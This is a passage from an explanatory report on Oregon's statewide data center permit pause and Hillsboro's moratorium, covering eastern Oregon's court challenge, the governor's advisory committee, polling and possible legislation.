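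- **Water permits for data centers.** In a March presentation, Kucinski (2026) of DEQ described two types. One, under the federal Clean Water Act, covers discharges to rivers and other surface water. The other is a state permit for wastewater that goes elsewhere, such as onto land.
- **Wastewater permits for cities and counties**, if they want to renew or change a permit to accommodate data centers.

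Most of the largest data centers could not be built without these permits. A smaller one might not need them, especially if it avoided diesel generators. Verrus, for example, has a design that uses batteries for backup power.

During Kotek's pause, DEQ staff keep working on a draft permit until it is ready for public comment, according to agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow in OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). A company could therefore get through much of the process by July.

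New York has a similar pause with a size limit. Its governor's order suspends certain environmental approvals for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes an environmental impact study, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). That limit would cover Aligned's 72-megawatt data center in Hillsboro but exempt many smaller ones. A slow study would also prolong New York's pause, while Oregon's has a fixed end date.

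### What does the state pause add in Hillsboro?

The state pause can affect projects that the city's moratorium does not cover. If one of the seven sites already under way in Hillsboro still needed an air permit for its generators in October, the state could delay it until July 2027. A site that already had its permits could continue. Neither the city nor DEQ appears to have published how many of the seven still needed a permit.

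Water permits probably matter less in Hillsboro, where most data centers recirculate their cooling water. The state pause doesn't cover grid batteries, so only the city's moratorium stops them.

The state pause also lasts longer. Even if the council extended the city's moratorium by the full six months, it would end in late May, about five weeks before the state pause ends.

### Why does eastern Oregon object?

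Oregon's largest data centers are in the east of the state, in Umatilla and Morrow counties, and most of them belong to Amazon. When Kotek paused the use of state land in September, local officials there expected little effect (Sierra, 2026, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*). But after the October directive, the city council in Umatilla, a small town on the Columbia River, declared an emergency on October 20 "due to the threat of widespread financial loss".

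Umatilla estimated that the pause would cost it $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements. In a court petition on November 11, the city and the surrounding county added that the pause could drive away more than $1.2 billion in private investment still under negotiation. All three estimates come from governments that want the pause lifted, and the $1.2 billion is what companies might spend, only part of which would reach the public.

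The town's worry is still reasonable, because its finances depend on a few very large sites. In its budget message, the City of Umatilla (2025) blamed a decline mainly on one data center campus, where old servers were coming off the tax roll and others were losing value. New construction across the city, worth more than $30 million, offset part of the loss. Such a town may need to keep adding new projects just to stop its revenue from falling.

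Data center companies also pay for public projects directly. The City of Umatilla's *City Council Refers Police Station Bond Measure to November 2025 Ballot* (2025) said the companies would cover 93.5% of the cost of a new police station. That would be about $18.5 million of the $19.8 million total, leaving taxpayers to pay $1.3 million.

Hillsboro's data centers pay far more tax in total, about $61 million in 2025, but the city also has Intel and many other employers. A pause there mostly means giving up future growth in revenue. Other companies might also want the land, so Hillsboro can hope to replace a data center with a factory, which is harder for a remote farming town.

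Dependence on data centers can also be an argument for slowing down. At the October 20 meeting, Umatilla resident Mary Cahill wondered whether the town had become too dependent on them. If Amazon stopped building for its own reasons, the town would face the same losses, and residents would have nobody to petition.

Critics also question how openly these governments deal with Amazon. The nonprofit Oregon Rural Action found that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments had signed non-disclosure agreements with the company, as OPB reported. In a 2017 email, Amazon declined to give Hermiston wastewater data unless the city signed one. The agreements make it harder for residents to weigh the revenue against the drawbacks, though they don't show that the revenue estimates are wrong.

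### Can the governor do this without the Legislature?

Umatilla and the county argue that Kotek overstepped. She did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule, so in their view the agency must keep judging each application on its merits. They want a judge to order DEQ to resume those reviews. Kotek's office told OPB that the pause falls "within the agency's administrative authority".

Kotek's statements may help the petitioners, because the governor had said repeatedly that only lawmakers could impose a statewide moratorium, and the permit pause does much of what a moratorium would do. The state's best answer is probably that DEQ is delaying decisions for a few months, not banning anything. The court would then have to decide whether an agency's existing rules let it delay one industry's permits as a group. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling as of early December. Even if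 the petitioners won, Hillsboro's moratorium would stay in place, because it rests on a different law.

### What has the governor's advisory committee found?

Kotek asked the committee to analyze the costs and benefits of data centers in Oregon. After seven fact-finding meetings over nine months, it instead published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" in September, according to The Corvallis Advocate. An earlier survey by the committee found widespread opposition to new data centers.

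A July letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists the committee's seven members. They include two academics, the director of a business group concerned with climate, and Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County commission. Dorran's county is now fighting the permit pause in court, so the committee may find it hard to agree on a moratorium.

In June, Davis Wright Tremaine expected the final report and recommendations in October. But Kotek was still waiting for the recommendations on October 9, and the public could comment on the preliminary report until October 24. This delay affects Hillsboro because the city plans to act on the state's recommendations in the second phase of its work.

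### How many Oregonians want a ban?

Polls in 2026 found large majorities against data centers, but they asked about different things:

| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DHM Research, August | Oregonians | 71% opposed data centers, 73% opposed tax breaks for them and 66% wanted cities to ban their construction |
| Commissioned by OPB, reported in October | Likely Oregon voters | Nearly two-thirds favored a temporary ban |
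| Gallup, earlier in 2026 | Americans | About 70% opposed construction in their own area |

Brannan reported that the August findings were consistent across political parties. Support for a temporary ban is the most relevant result for Hillsboro, although none of these polls measured opinion in the city. They also don't show how long people think a ban should last, which is one of the main questions for the Legislature.

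### What could the Legislature do in January?

A coalition that includes 1000 Friends of Oregon wants lawmakers to pass a three-year moratorium on new data centers, so that the state has time to study them and write laws. Oregon Rural Action and several of the Washington County candidates who won in November also support it. At a September rally at the Capitol, campaigners asked that the moratorium cover "new and expanding large-scale data centers", according to Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A law would need to define "large-scale". New York's 50-megawatt limit would exempt many more buildings than the 20-megawatt threshold in Oregon's electricity law.

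Governor Kotek spoke at the rally and supports a temporary moratorium, though not necessarily a three-year one. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that she told the crowd "the Legislature needs to step up next year". Lawmakers expect a wide range of bills when they convene in January, many of them in response to the advisory committee. Oregon Rural Action wants new laws on water, electricity and non-disclosure agreements as well. Lawmakers must also decide what should follow HB 4084's pause on tax breaks.

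A long moratorium carries more legal risk than a short one. In May, Hill County, Texas, halted new data centers in its unincorporated areas for a year. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, claiming the halt had made those rights worthless. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company is seeking $100 million, arguing in part that the county took its property without compensation.

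The law firm thinks the company's strongest argument may be that Texas counties have no power to adopt a moratorium. That argument would be weak against Hillsboro, because Oregon law expressly lets cities adopt them. Landowners there would also struggle to win compensation, since they can still use industrial land for a factory or warehouse, and the first pause lasted only four months. A three-year pause would give them a better case that they had suffered a serious loss, especially if the state also stopped projects on which companies had already spent heavily.
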